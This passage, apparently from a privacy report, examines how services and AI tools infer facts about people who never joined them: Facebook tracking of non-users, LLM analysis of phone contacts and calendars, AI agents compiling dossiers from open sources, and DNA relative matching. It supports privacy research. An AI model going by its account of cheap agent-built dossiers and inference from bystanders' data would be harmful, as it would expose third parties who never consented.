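Bagrow and colleagues argue that predicting a person's words could lead to a profile of them. Someone could train a language model on the friends' posts and use it to estimate how likely the absent person is to make certain statements about a political party. The limit on how accurately words can be predicted also limits how good such a model could be. But the researchers did not test whether the estimates would match the person's politics, and a high limit for ordinary words doesn't imply a high limit for the few words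 that reveal something private.

Two other findings by Bagrow and colleagues suggest that friends' posts may be less useful for inferring private attributes. Friends' posts held less long-term information than the person's own, and facts such as religion are presumably long-term. Posts from friends who often mentioned the person also predicted that person better than posts from friends who rarely did, and somebody who never joined would have no such exchanges on the service. Bagrow and colleagues note that a user who leaves can change what their friends go on to write, and that only an experiment could show by how much.

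### Browsing records and real non-users

A service can also learn about outsiders without knowing any of their friends. *Facebook Shadow Profiles* (Aguiar, Peukert and colleagues, 2022) studied the "Like" and "Share" buttons on many websites. A page with such a button contacts Facebook's servers when it loads, so Facebook could use cookies to record the visit even if the visitor never clicked the button. In 2016, 4,989 Americans let the research firm Nielsen record a year of their desktop browsing. The researchers matched this browsing with a record of which websites connected to Facebook.

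Facebook could track 41% of its users' browsing time and 38% of non-users'. Some sites were missing from the records, so the overall share could range from 35%, if none of them connected to Facebook, to 47%, if all of them did. The two groups' shares were also almost identical on sensitive sites such as health and fitness sites, where Facebook could track 64% of users' time and 63% of non-users'.

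This kind of tracking collects data about non-users directly, and blocking the trackers would stop it. Facebook can then use the data to infer non-users' traits. Its users have told it their age and gender, so it can learn which browsing habits go with which traits and apply the pattern to people who never told it anything. Aguiar and colleagues trained a classifier on 3,747 Facebook users and tested it on 1,106 people who had not visited Facebook. The table gives the AUC for each trait.

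| Trait | Facebook users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–17 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Aged 18–24 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Aged 25–34 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Aged 35–45 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Children in household | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Female | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Higher education | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| High income | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Lives in a swing state | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Unemployed | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The classifier did worse on non-users for nine of the ten traits. An AUC of 0.62 for gender means that, given a random woman and a random man, the classifier would rank the woman as more likely to be female 62% of the time. When it had to give a yes-or-no answer, its balanced accuracy for high income, unemployment and ages 35 to 45 was 0.50, the same as random guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on people with the trait and its accuracy on people without it, so it can't score well on a rare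 trait by always answering no.

These predictions are modest, but Aguiar and colleagues argue that they are a lower bound, because Facebook has longer browsing histories, sees individual pages instead of only site names, and knows more about its users than age and gender. Part of the drop for non-users may also reflect how little data there was, since they averaged about 450 clicks in the year, compared with about 4,700 for users.

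Since 2016, some browsers and devices have started blocking the cookies that made this tracking possible. Aguiar and colleagues expect other techniques to replace them, such as recognising a device by its settings. They also point out that other companies could also have tracked people this way. By 2020, Facebook's buttons were on 40% of the 1,000 most popular websites, and Google's scripts were on 80%.

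### How well the stand-ins represent people who never join

Every "non-user" in the Friendster and Twitter experiments later joined the service, because the researchers needed their actual data to check the predictions. People often join a service because their friends are there, so those who never join may have fewer friends on it, or they may be less like the friends they do have there. In either case, the experiments would overstate what a service can infer about people who never join.

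Horvát and colleagues considered this problem, citing two studies from 2006 and 2009. These found that students on Facebook differed from other students in age, ethnicity and gender, but not in life satisfaction, social trust or concern about privacy. Neither study directly measured how sociable the two groups were, the difference that would matter most for a method based on contacts.

The partial-profile test has a similar problem. Its users had all stated their orientation publicly, and the researchers simulated withholding by hiding it for a random selection of them. People who really conceal their orientation may have friends who conceal theirs too, and a classifier trained on open people with open friends could do worse on them.

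Aguiar and colleagues come closest to testing real non-users. Their 1,106 people had not used Facebook on a desktop computer for a year, though some may have used it on their phones, which the data did not cover. Even so, these non-users' browsing differed measurably from that of users. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, two Facebook users scored 0.18 on average, a user and a non-user 0.12, and two non-users 0.08. A classifier trained on users therefore had less information for making predictions about non-users, who differed both from users and from one another. The drop from 0.76 to 0.62 for gender shows how much accuracy can fall, but it comes from browsing data and is weak evidence about friendship networks.

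The experiments may also understate the risk. The researchers mostly used public data and simple methods, in Garcia's case deliberately. A platform has private messages, location logs and more powerful classifiers than the researchers used between 2012 and 2018. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The experiments give good evidence that a service can often infer things about people outside it more accurately than chance, but they don't give an accuracy figure that anyone could apply to Ruth.

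Garcia and colleagues suggest recruiting people who have never used a service, asking them to volunteer the facts in question, and comparing these with predictions from the contact lists that the service holds. The lists are usually proprietary, so the service would have to cooperate.

### What companies have been shown to do

These experiments concern what a service could do. Sarigol and colleagues state that they offer no evidence that shadow profiles exist, and Garcia and colleagues say the same about their Twitter study. Greenemeier repeats Garcia's caution in *Social Media Sites Can Profile Your Contacts*, a *Scientific American* podcast. Evidence about what services actually do comes from complaints, one accident and the companies' own statements.

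In 2011 the campaign group Europe-v-Facebook accused Facebook of gathering non-users' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Two years later, according to Science News, a Facebook bug exposed the email addresses and phone numbers of some 6 million users to their friends, even where the users had not made them public. After Facebook fixed the bug, some people noticed that the company had phone numbers for them that they had never supplied. It had taken the numbers from their friends' contact lists and attached them to their accounts.

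The 2013 bug is the best evidence that a company has kept shadow profiles of a kind. It shows that Facebook collected people's phone numbers and email addresses from others and matched them to the right person. But the bug is not evidence that Facebook predicted anything, because somebody had supplied these details, and the people affected were members. Facebook officials said at the time that there had been no breach of privacy. According to Sarigol and colleagues, the officials reasoned that the data belonged to Facebook because members had submitted it voluntarily.

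Facebook has denied keeping "shadow accounts or profiles" on people without accounts, Techlicious reported. When members of the US Congress and the European Parliament questioned its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2018, he said he did not know about shadow profiles or how much data Facebook collected on non-users. His answer doesn't settle whether the company had such profiles. Facebook had a commercial reason to want them, because since 2016 it had sold targeted advertising on other companies' sites, where some visitors were not its members.

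In their current notices, which are more informative than the testimony, Meta, WhatsApp and OpenAI acknowledge keeping some contact data on people without accounts, but none of them lists predicting personal traits among its uses. WhatsApp stores links between hashed phone numbers and the people who uploaded them. Horvát and colleagues' method needs this kind of input, but nothing in the notices shows that a company has used the links that way.

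## What language models and AI agents add

The Friendster classifier needed a map of friendships and the stated romantic interests of about a million people. A large language model, which learns from enormous amounts of text, needs neither. Someone can give it the contents of one phone and ask, in ordinary words, what those contents suggest about the people who appear there.

Suppose Ruth's sister has a calendar entry that reads "drive Ruth to oncology" and repeats every three weeks. The network methods can't interpret the entry, so they would use the sister's phone only to establish that the two women know each other. A language model can read it and conclude that Ruth is probably having cancer treatment. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the advertising industry mined structured records for decades, such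 as purchases, GPS coordinates and visited web addresses, and can now mine photos, inboxes and calendars too. People record a lot about each other in those places.

A language model also needs no training set for the trait it predicts. It has learned from general text what repeated oncology appointments usually mean, so Ruth's friends can't weaken its prediction by keeping their own illnesses private. But without labelled examples, the model's user has no measure of precision or recall for answers like "Ruth probably has cancer".

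AI agents reduce the time people spend searching. An agent is a language model that can run searches, open pages and choose its next step from what it finds. Suppose Ruth appears in an aunt's obituary, a parish newsletter and the results of a charity run. Anyone could already read all three, but finding them and working out that they concern the same Ruth used to take someone hours.

### What one phone reveals about other people

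Radway and colleagues built an app called Priva-See to find out what an ordinary app could learn. It asks for access to photos, location, contacts, the calendar and, on iPhones, reminders, all among the permissions popular social media apps request most often. They paid 465 American adults to take part. The app sent up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the phone's current location and ten photos to two freely available 2024 language models running on university computers. The models drafted inferences about sensitive subjects such as health, politics and relationships, and a further step kept the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right. About three minutes later, participants saw these five and rated the accuracy of each.

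They rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, and 30.9% somewhat or extremely inaccurate, and were neutral about the rest. Radway and colleagues compare this with an earlier finding that major data brokers were right about people's gender and age bracket only 24.4% of the time. The comparison favors Priva-See, because the brokers had to answer the same question about everybody, while Priva-See could pick the claims that looked safest.

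The study also has no base rate. Radway and colleagues could have measured one by showing participants inferences about other people and counting how often those seemed accurate. One inference described a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income and probably some dependents, which would fit millions of Americans. However, they regard their figures as a lower bound, because a large company would have more photos, more computing time and better models.

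They also sorted the inferences by whom they concerned:

| Subject of the inference | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| The user | 70.3% |
| The user or someone close to them | 23.9% |
| Family or a relationship | 9.6% |
| A child | 2.2% |
| Someone else | 0.8% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because one inference could have several subjects. The first row excludes 29.7% of inferences and the other four add up to 36.5%, so between 30% and 37% concerned, or may have concerned, someone other than the phone's owner.

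Most of these belong to the second row, where the wording left unclear whom the model meant. For example, one participant rated as accurate the inference that they or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition. Such vague wording protects Ruth less than it seems to, because her sister has only a few close relatives and friends, and anyone who knows that the sister has no children can rule the sister out.

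About 2.3% of the inferences included the names of users, friends or relatives. One inference rested on a calendar entry that consisted of somebody's name and the word "Ultrasound". In another case, the model concluded that the phone's owner belonged to the Latter-day Saint church because the organisation names in their contact list included a term common in that church. The contacts with that label had given the app nothing, but the label suggests that they are members too. Radway and colleagues noticed that people often use the organisation field to record how they know someone, for example "Tinder". An app would get such notes if it uploaded whole contact entries rather than only phone numbers. Accuracy was above average when the model's explanation mentioned calendar entries (59.3%) or contacts (53.9%), the kinds of data most likely to name other people.

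Among the inaccuracies that participants identified in the inferences and the models' explanations for them, 11.9% attached a true fact to the wrong person. One participant wrote that their husband had a moderately high income and they did not. For another, the model inferred from photos of someone beside a horse that the participant probably owned or rode one, but the photos showed the participant's daughter. Radway and colleagues call such errors "accurate-adjacent" because an advertiser could still use them. The study counts them as mistakes about the phone's owner, but they are correct inferences about the husband and the daughter, who never installed the app.

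Wrong assumptions about income were the most common error, making up a third of inaccuracies. A model might assume that a person living in a rich area is rich. This is inference from strangers who resemble the person, and it fails when the resemblance is superficial. Such errors may be less common outside the study, since 28.7% of its participants earned under $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of the US population.

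All of these ratings came from the phone's owner, even when the inference was about a relative. Ruth's sister might not know about a diagnosis that Ruth has kept from her, or she might confirm one that Ruth doesn't have. The accuracy figures are therefore good evidence for inferences about phone owners but weak evidence for inferences about the people around them. A better test would run the model on one sister's phone and have the other sister rate the inferences about herself.

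The consent also came from the phone's owner. In their ethics statement, Radway and colleagues list participants, other smartphone users, developers, and a group of researchers and regulators as affected, but not the people who appear in participants' photos and calendars. One participant objected that an accurate inference about a connection to addiction recovery could expose which of their acquaintances were in recovery.

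Participants became less willing to grant permissions after seeing the inferences, and 52% said they would change what they share. Their willingness fell least for contacts, which people were already reluctant to share. Radway and colleagues recommend that phones warn owners what an app could infer before they agree. The warning might persuade Ruth's sister to share less, but Ruth would not see it.

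### Dossiers from open sources

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had an agent write dossiers on consenting volunteers from sources that anyone can query online, without phone data. Starting from each volunteer's name and enough detail to rule out namesakes, the agent produced about 140 dossiers, according to Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a report on a Russian security news site. The average dossier was 12,800 words long and cost about $100. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce the same dossier.

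The researchers also hired three private investigators and gave them and the agent 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, covering family, relationships and home addresses. In about four hours, the investigators answered 55% correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent matched that score for $16 and reached 78% with a $70 budget. The investigators were at a disadvantage because they couldn't interview anyone or visit any places, and seven people is a small sample. Even so, the cost difference would disappear only if the agent were far worse than it looked.

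For someone like Ruth, it matters whose traces the agent used. One volunteer learned that the agent had identified her as a colonel's daughter, although neither she nor her father had ever written this publicly. Either someone else had published the connection or the agent had inferred it from other records, so she had no post of her own to delete. Another dossier described how a volunteer's father had disappeared from the family home, including the town and the date, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know. Antipov mentions a third dossier with information about a relative in a psychiatric institution. He reports that some of the surprises came from what relatives or acquaintances had left online.

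A fourth dossier exposed an affair by showing that the dates of two relationships overlapped. Dates like these can come from a partner's posts as well as the volunteer's own.

The other well-known findings came mostly from the volunteers' own data. The agent worked out one volunteer's home address from their email domain and linked anonymous accounts to the people who ran them. The study is therefore strong evidence about people who have left data about themselves, but only suggestive about people who haven't. All the volunteers had agreed to take part, but each dossier was partly about people who had not, such as the colonel, the missing father and the relative in the institution.

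The agent also made mistakes about relatives. It took a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat to be the profile of a volunteer's sister. Nearly 97% of the volunteers found at least one error, but a detailed check of 20 dossiers found that only about 3% of the claims were false. Both figures can be true because the dossiers are so long. At that rate, a dossier with 500 claims would contain about 15 false ones, and a reader who has already checked several true claims may well believe them. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an account from a Chinese technology outlet, adds that 13% of the false statements could have caused serious harm, including one that wrongly accused a participant of exaggerating their achievements.

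Paleka and colleagues think the main danger is that agents make investigations cheap. Most people's scattered traces used to be safe because nobody would pay to assemble them, a protection American law calls practical obscurity. At the investigators' average rate of $72 an hour, 30 hours of work would cost about $2,200, so an agent that charges $100 makes it affordable to investigate people who were not worth the expense before. The saving probably matters most for people who have left few traces, since an investigator who found nothing on Ruth's own pages would soon have to decide whether to spend another afternoon on her relatives' pages.

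According to 爱范儿, the one volunteer who tried to hide by planting false details online had little success. The details included a wrong birth year and an invented girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements. The agent reported that the target was deliberately planting misleading information. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, making the agent use about 5% more of its budget.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, report even lower costs. Their agent built profiles in under ten minutes for less than $3 each, with over 90% of the facts correct. Their scenario typically begins with a name and an affiliation from a site such as Google Scholar, so it describes people whose work leaves a public record. Their account of who publishes personal details applies more widely. Universities, employers and community groups post material for their own purposes, such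 as newsletters listing scholarship winners, and are unwilling to take it down later. In some incidents the researchers studied, AI tools kept showing people's details, including phone numbers, after the original posts were gone.

Companies are also interested in the people around a target. In September 2026, Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the facial recognition company Clearview was testing a tool that can find a person's possible addresses, employers, social accounts and associates. A search for Ruth's sister could therefore list Ruth as an associate.

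Most studies of profiling with language models start from what the target wrote or saw, so they do not apply to non-participants. The Australian research centre ADM+S described a study in which models inferred the traits of 891 Facebook users from the advertisements each had seen, over 200 times more cheaply than human analysts could. In another, reported by CyberScoop, a model correctly identified 9 of the 125 people in a set of profiles supplied by the AI company Anthropic. Neither method would work on someone who has never had an account, because there would be no advertisement history or profile to analyse. These studies show how much people can reveal without meaning to, which is a reason to opt out rather than evidence that opting out fails.

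### What people tell chatbots about others

People also tell chatbots about each other directly. If Ruth's sister wants help answering an upset message, she may paste in the whole conversation, including everything Ruth wrote. Hussain and colleagues cite research on a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations, in which users revealed identifying information about themselves and other people. One user, a journalist, pasted in WhatsApp messages containing a third person's information to get help with an article. The person typing controls any privacy settings on such a conversation.

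An assistant with a memory, or with access to its user's email and files, can draw on more than a single conversation. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user and ended up involving other people. One risk it describes is that an agent combines scattered traces from messages, calendars and documents into a sensitive inference about someone in the user's life. Very little of the research concerns this situation. The review assigned the other people in its cases to roles 123 times. In 100 of these, the people used the assistant or dealt with it themselves. In 15, a microphone or camera picked them up, or the assistant's output reached them. The remaining 8 were people like Ruth, who appeared only in the user's data.

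The review also recorded what researchers had done about each of the 118 risks it identified. They had built or tested a safeguard for 32 of them (27.1%), only suggested one for 70, and done nothing for 16. The built or tested safeguards include filters that keep bystanders' voices and images away from the model. Limits on what an assistant may work out by combining harmless details had only been suggested. Companies may have protections in their products that they haven't published, so these numbers describe only the research.

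Any safeguard inside the model depends on whether the model detects that someone else is involved. Hussain and colleagues tested this with IDP-Bench, a set of 97 invented everyday situations in which one person is about to share something that also concerns others, such as a group photo or a shared calendar. They asked eight open models from 2024 about each situation. Six of the eight correctly identified the information as belonging to several people more than 90% of the time. The models were worse at naming the other people affected, with the best scoring about 80% and the other seven below 74%.

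The largest Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly judged the sharing inappropriate in more than 90% of cases, but it could name the others affected only 61% to 64% of the time. It could refuse to send the photo, but it often wouldn't be able to say whose permission was missing or whose details to leave out.

That high score for judgement also has a base-rate problem, because sharing would be wrong in every situation in the benchmark. A model that always answered "no" would score 100%. The results can't distinguish a model that protects Ruth from one that objects to everything, which users would soon switch off. Hussain and colleagues also did not test what the models do when they have tools and a task to finish. They cite earlier work in which a model's answers to privacy questions poorly predicted what it did when carrying out instructions. Newer models may well do better,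 but the benchmark doesn't cover them.

### The case against "everything from everything"

Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) think many people too readily accept the claim that AI can infer anything about anybody from any scrap of data. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, they call this claim "everything from everything." Results like those above can suggest that it is true. If it were, laws that specially protect categories such as health data would be pointless, because a company could recover the same facts from shopping lists. Engelmann and Nissenbaum use "privacy nihilism" to mean giving up on the categories for this reason.

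Their main objection is that many impressive inferences rest on what they call conceptual overfitting. A developer wants to measure something complicated, has only data that represent it badly or not at all, and treats the data as if they measured it. The model may then score well on its own test without having learned what it is named for.

One explanation in Priva-See used the user's location and the neighbourhood's voting history to conclude that the user was probably a Democrat. It then used the area's reputation for diversity to suggest that the user might be involved in the LGBTQ+ community. A district's reputation is a poor measure of one resident's life, and the large share of wrong guesses about income came from the same kind of reasoning. On this point the evidence supports Engelmann and Nissenbaum.

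The dossiers are harder for them to dismiss, because the agent's questions had definite answers that the volunteers could check, such as whether the colonel is her father. The agent found these answers by connecting records that somebody had left. Engelmann and Nissenbaum distinguish the new claims about AI from the "Sherlock Holmesian piecing together of disconnected information" that people already feared when governments computerised tax and health records in the 1970s and 1980s. Paleka and colleagues' agent did this piecing together at a price that makes it practical for ordinary people. That strengthens the old fear a great deal but gives little support to the claim that AI can infer "everything from everything", since even with the larger budget the agent failed to answer 22% of the questions correctly.

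A model's ability to infer a fact about Ruth thus depends heavily on whether anyone has written it down. If her sister's calendar mentions oncology, a model only needs to read it. If nobody has recorded her religion, a model has to infer it from her neighbourhood and friends, as the older classifiers did, and it can be wrong in the same ways. A wrong answer can still hurt her, because a company that buys the profile may not check it.

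Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that AI inference undermines any rule based only on the type of data. They prefer contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits the setting it came from. Whether it does also depends on who sends the information, who receives it and for what purpose. Ruth's appointments belong in her sister's calendar because her sister drives her to them. Putting the same details in an advertiser's profile of Ruth would break the terms on which she told her sister, even if her sister had given the app permission and the advertiser had guessed nothing.

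## Why one person's withdrawal changes so little

A prediction system learns general patterns from everybody's records, and it may also consult the record of the person in question. In the smoking example, withdrawing Ruth's supermarket record stopped the insurer from consulting it. But the insurer still estimated a 60% chance that she smokes, using patterns that would be almost the same if it had never learned from her record.

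### One record among ten thousand

Suppose a company has the records of 10,000 randomly chosen people in Ruth's region, and 3,000 of them smoke. It estimates the smoking rate at 30%. The usual measure of the error in such an estimate is the standard error, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a share *p* estimated from *n* people. Here that is √(0.3 × 0.7/10,000), or about 0.46 percentage points.

If Ruth withdraws, the estimate becomes 29.993% (2,999 out of 9,999) if she smokes, or 30.003% if she doesn't. The larger change, 0.007 percentage points, is about one sixty-fifth of the standard error, so nobody could tell from the estimate whether she had left.

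Mass withdrawals also change the estimate little if the people who leave are typical. The standard error depends on the square root of the sample size, so three quarters of the people would have to leave to double it. If 9,000 of the 10,000 left at random, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points, and the company could still easily distinguish a region where 30% of people smoke from one where 20% do.

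One person's withdrawal matters more in a small group. If the company has only 20 records for women of Ruth's age in her neighbourhood, six of them smokers, one smoker's withdrawal lowers the estimate from 30% to 26%. The estimate also depends on who leaves. If half of the smokers withdrew and nobody else did, the company would find 1,500 smokers among 8,500 people, or about 18%. A group acting together can distort a pattern in a way no single member can, although the company may be able to correct for it.

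### The tyranny of the minority

In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014), Barocas and Nissenbaum use Target's pregnancy prediction in an argument about consent. Target identified the distinctive purchases of the tiny share of customers who had joined its baby shower registry, then searched for the same purchases in other customers' records. This let it estimate every other customer's chance of being pregnant. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this "the tyranny of the minority" because the minority's choice to disclose affects the majority too.

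In their account, one person's refusal protects them less as the people who consent come closer to being a representative sample. Once the sample is representative, the company doesn't need to ask Ruth whether she is pregnant, because it can apply the rule it learned from the others to what she buys. Anonymity doesn't help either. A company that wants to know who has a certain illness could learn from anonymous medical files which everyday behaviour goes with the illness, then look for that behaviour in its own customers. This would be easier than working out whose files they are.

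The argument depends on the sample being representative as well as large. If women who sign up for a baby registry shop differently from those who don't, the rule will miss some of the pregnant women who didn't sign up, and the company may not know how many.

When the evidence is a network of friends, inference can work even if only a small minority discloses. In *You Are Who You Know*, Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues (2010) collected the Facebook friendships of 1,220 Rice University undergraduates in 2008. They took each student's year, major and residential college (the dormitory community where students live and eat) from the university's directory. They then gave an algorithm only some members of a college and used it to find the others.

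The algorithm starts with the known members and repeatedly adds the student who most raises the group's score. The score is the share of the group's friendships that stay inside the group, minus the share that would stay inside if friendships formed at random. The algorithm stops when adding anyone else would not raise the score. Given 20% of a college's members, it found over 80% of the rest, and more than 95% of the students it named were members.

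These students had about 71 friends each within the undergraduate network, so when 20% of people disclose their college, a typical student has about 14 friends who have done so. If one of those friends stops disclosing it, 13 still do. If only the student withholds their college, all 14 friends' disclosures remain available for the inference.

The same algorithm couldn't recover students' majors. Friends were 2.3 times as likely to share a major as chance would predict, but people with the same major didn't form the tight clusters the method relies on. Colleges were unusually easy to infer because Rice assigns students to them at random and usually keeps them there until they graduate. Among Facebook users in New Orleans, Mislove and colleagues found 7,203 groups of at least 15 people who shared some profile entry, but only 92 of those groups were strongly clustered.

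The 20% figure therefore applies to attributes that determine whom a person meets every day, not to religion or illness. On Friendster, more disclosure by other users improved predictions of hidden sexual orientation only modestly for gay men and hardly at all for straight men.

### Relatives in genetic databases

DNA is the clearest case because biology guarantees the link between people who disclose their data and people who don't. Consumer testing companies read roughly 700,000 points at which human genomes vary. Relatives share long stretches of DNA inherited from the same ancestor, and closer relatives tend to share more. A website that compares all its users' results can therefore find cousins who have never heard of each other.

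Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018), in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, studied 1.28 million people who had taken DNA tests. They projected that about 60% of searches for someone of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets*, a later review, cites an estimate that a database covering 2% of a population is enough to give nearly everyone in that population a third-cousin match. For Americans of European descent, 2% is about 3 million people, according to *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans*, in Science News.

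A database covering 2% of the population is likely to include a third cousin of any given person, because people have so many third cousins. An earlier version of the study, *Re-identification of genomic data using long range familial searches* (2018), assumed 2.5 children per couple, which gives a person about 188 third cousins. If the database holds a random 2% of the population, the chance that it includes none of the 188 is 0.98¹⁸⁸, or about 2%. This estimate is rough because some third cousins share too little DNA to detect, which lowers the chance of a match, while second cousins and closer relatives raise it.

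By the same calculation, more than four in five users would have to delete their data to cut a person's chance of having a third cousin in the database to one half, because coverage would have to fall from 2% to about 0.37% of the population. Ruth's refusal to take a test does not affect this chance. At 2% coverage, she has nearly four third cousins in the database on average, so if one deletes their data, others probably remain.

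Erlich and colleagues estimated that a third-cousin match leaves about 850 relatives who could be the person sought. Knowing where the person lives to within 100 miles excludes 57% of them, and knowing their age to within ten years excludes 91% of the rest, leaving about 33. Knowing their sex halves that to 16 or 17, and knowing their exact year of birth instead of a ten-year range would reduce it to one or two.

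Ellen Greytak of Parabon NanoLabs, a company that helps the police with such searches, is more cautious. She told Science News that the gulf between a match and an identification is "absolutely massive". Adoptions, intermarriage and false names can make a family tree misleading. The researchers identified one woman in a day from her anonymous record in a public research project, but her cousins had already worked out part of the family tree.

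Even with those difficulties, the method has led police to people who would otherwise have escaped notice. The best-known case is the Golden State Killer, who committed murders and rapes in California in the 1970s and 1980s. Investigators uploaded a DNA profile from a crime scene to GEDmatch, a website where people compare their test results, and found a possible third cousin. Five genealogists spent four months on the family tree before police arrested Joseph DeAngelo in April 2018. *Use of online DNA databases by law enforcement leads to backlash* (Spencer, 2019) reports that police had solved at least 50 other killings and rapes this way by June 2019.

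GEDmatch had allowed police searches only for homicides and sexual assaults, but it made an exception for a violent assault in a Utah church, and the search led detectives to a 17-year-old through his great-uncle's DNA. After complaints, in May 2019, GEDmatch opted every profile out of police searches until its owner opted back in, a change no individual user could have made. Spencer reported that this closed off more than a million profiles and that some 50,000 users had opted back in, a reduction of about 95% in the profiles police could search.

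Suppose a database covers 0.5% of a population. By the same calculation, 61% of people have a third cousin in it. If 95% of the profiles close, that share falls to about 5%. According to DNAeXplained's *GEDmatch Implements Required Opt-In for Law Enforcement Matching* (2019), every database is biased towards whatever the default is.

The change still left the decision to people who had uploaded their DNA. If Ruth's cousin opts back in, the police can find Ruth again. Opinion polls often leave out relatives' consent too. In one that Spencer cites, half of Americans wanted the police to have genetic data only with the consent of the person tested, but the suspects in these cases were that person's relatives.

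The default also has exceptions. The Federal Judicial Center notes that at least one investigator has obtained a warrant to search all of GEDmatch, although that investigator wanted to see matches that an earlier search had already found. The site now has about 2 million profiles, according to *Past, Present and Future Perspectives of Forensic Genetics*, and users can still keep theirs out of police searches.

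The largest test of individual deletion came in March 2025, when the testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy and customers rushed to delete their data before it could be sold. By June, 1.9 million of the 15 million customers had done so, according to The Record's *23andMe leadership grilled by lawmakers demanding answers about data security*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reported that a court approved the sale later that month to TTAM, a nonprofit founded by 23andMe's former chief executive. Customers can still delete their data. Smalley (2026) reported in *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings* that a proposed settlement preserves that right and the right to have saliva samples destroyed.

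People who deleted their data kept their health predispositions from the new owner and from future thieves like the hackers who stole data on nearly 7 million people in 2023. Their relatives gained much less. At a Congressional hearing on the sale, published as *Securing Americans' Genetic Information* (2025), the law professor Margaret Hu described genetic data as "relational". If 13% of the people in the database left at random, someone who had four third cousins in it would still have 3.5 on average.

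The risk from 23andMe's database also differed from GEDmatch's. In 2018 the company did not accept outside files, so investigators could not simply upload a crime-scene profile.

### What differential privacy promises

Statistical agencies face this arithmetic from the other side. They want to publish patterns without exposing anyone who answered their questions. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a computation's output barely depends on whether any one person's record is included, and the US Census Bureau adopted it for the 2020 census. A computation *M* that includes some deliberate randomness is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results,

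P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0.1, *e*^ε is about 1.105, so joining or leaving changes the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. A result with a 20% chance of appearing without Ruth's record has at most a 22.1% chance of appearing with it. The limit also applies to whatever people do with the result. If certain results would lead an insurer to raise Ruth's premium, her taking part makes that increase at most about 10.5% more likely.

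The usual way to get this guarantee is to add random noise. One person can change the number of smokers in a sample by at most 1, so at ε = 0.1 a statistician adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to the count. This hides Ruth's contribution, but in a sample of 10,000 people it shifts the estimated smoking rate by only about 0.14 percentage points, less than a third of the sampling error.

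A differentially private study can still show that smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer assumes everyone has a 5% lifetime risk, then reads a study that puts the risk at 15% for smokers and 1% for non-smokers. Its estimate for a smoker triples, even if that smoker took no part in the study.

Differential privacy deliberately compares a publication with one made without the person's record, rather than comparing what an observer believes about the person before and after the publication. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that the before-and-after comparison would count any general knowledge as a violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer.

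Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal because Ruth's own record, *R*, was in the data along with everybody else's, *O*. It does not limit the difference between P(A | *O*) and P(A), which is what matters to someone who never took part. If joining a study makes almost no difference to a participant, neither does refusing to join.

### When relatives' records carry the same fact

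The guarantee also weakens when other people's records contain information about Ruth. Suppose she and three relatives take part in a study, and either all four have a certain genetic variant or none does. Changing Ruth's status now changes four records, so the bound applies four times and becomes *e*^0.4, or about 1.49. An observer who initially gave her a 50% chance of having the variant could end up 60% sure of her status. With unrelated participants, the limit would be 52.5%.

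If Ruth then leaves the study, the three relatives' records still give a factor of *e*^0.3, or 1.35, and the observer could reach 57%.

*No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala, 2011) illustrates this point with a contagious disease that infects either all ten members of a family or none of them. The paper also proves that no method can both guarantee privacy and give useful results without some assumption about how the data were generated. One such assumption, that people's records are independent, is often wrong for families.

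Inferential privacy limits how much a result can change an observer's beliefs about a person, whether the change comes from that person's record or other people's. When records are independent, differential privacy provides it automatically. When they are correlated, the protection can be much weaker, and if there is no limit on what the observer may already know, no useful result can provide it. In *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016), Ghosh and Kleinberg worked out how much protection survives under limited correlation, for example when relatives tend to share traits.

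Suppose that half of all people have the variant, and that each of Ruth's three relatives matches her three times out of four, independently of the others. The largest possible factor is then about 1.28, between the 1.105 for strangers and the 1.49 for perfect copies. To give Ruth as much protection as a stranger, a statistician would have to choose a smaller ε and add more noise. Ruth can't do this by opting out, because whoever runs the study chooses ε.

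### Deletion and machine unlearning

Deleting a record from a database doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Machine unlearning techniques change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. The obvious way is to retrain the model from scratch without those records, but this takes a lot of computation for large models, so researchers look for procedures that need less and come close to the same result.

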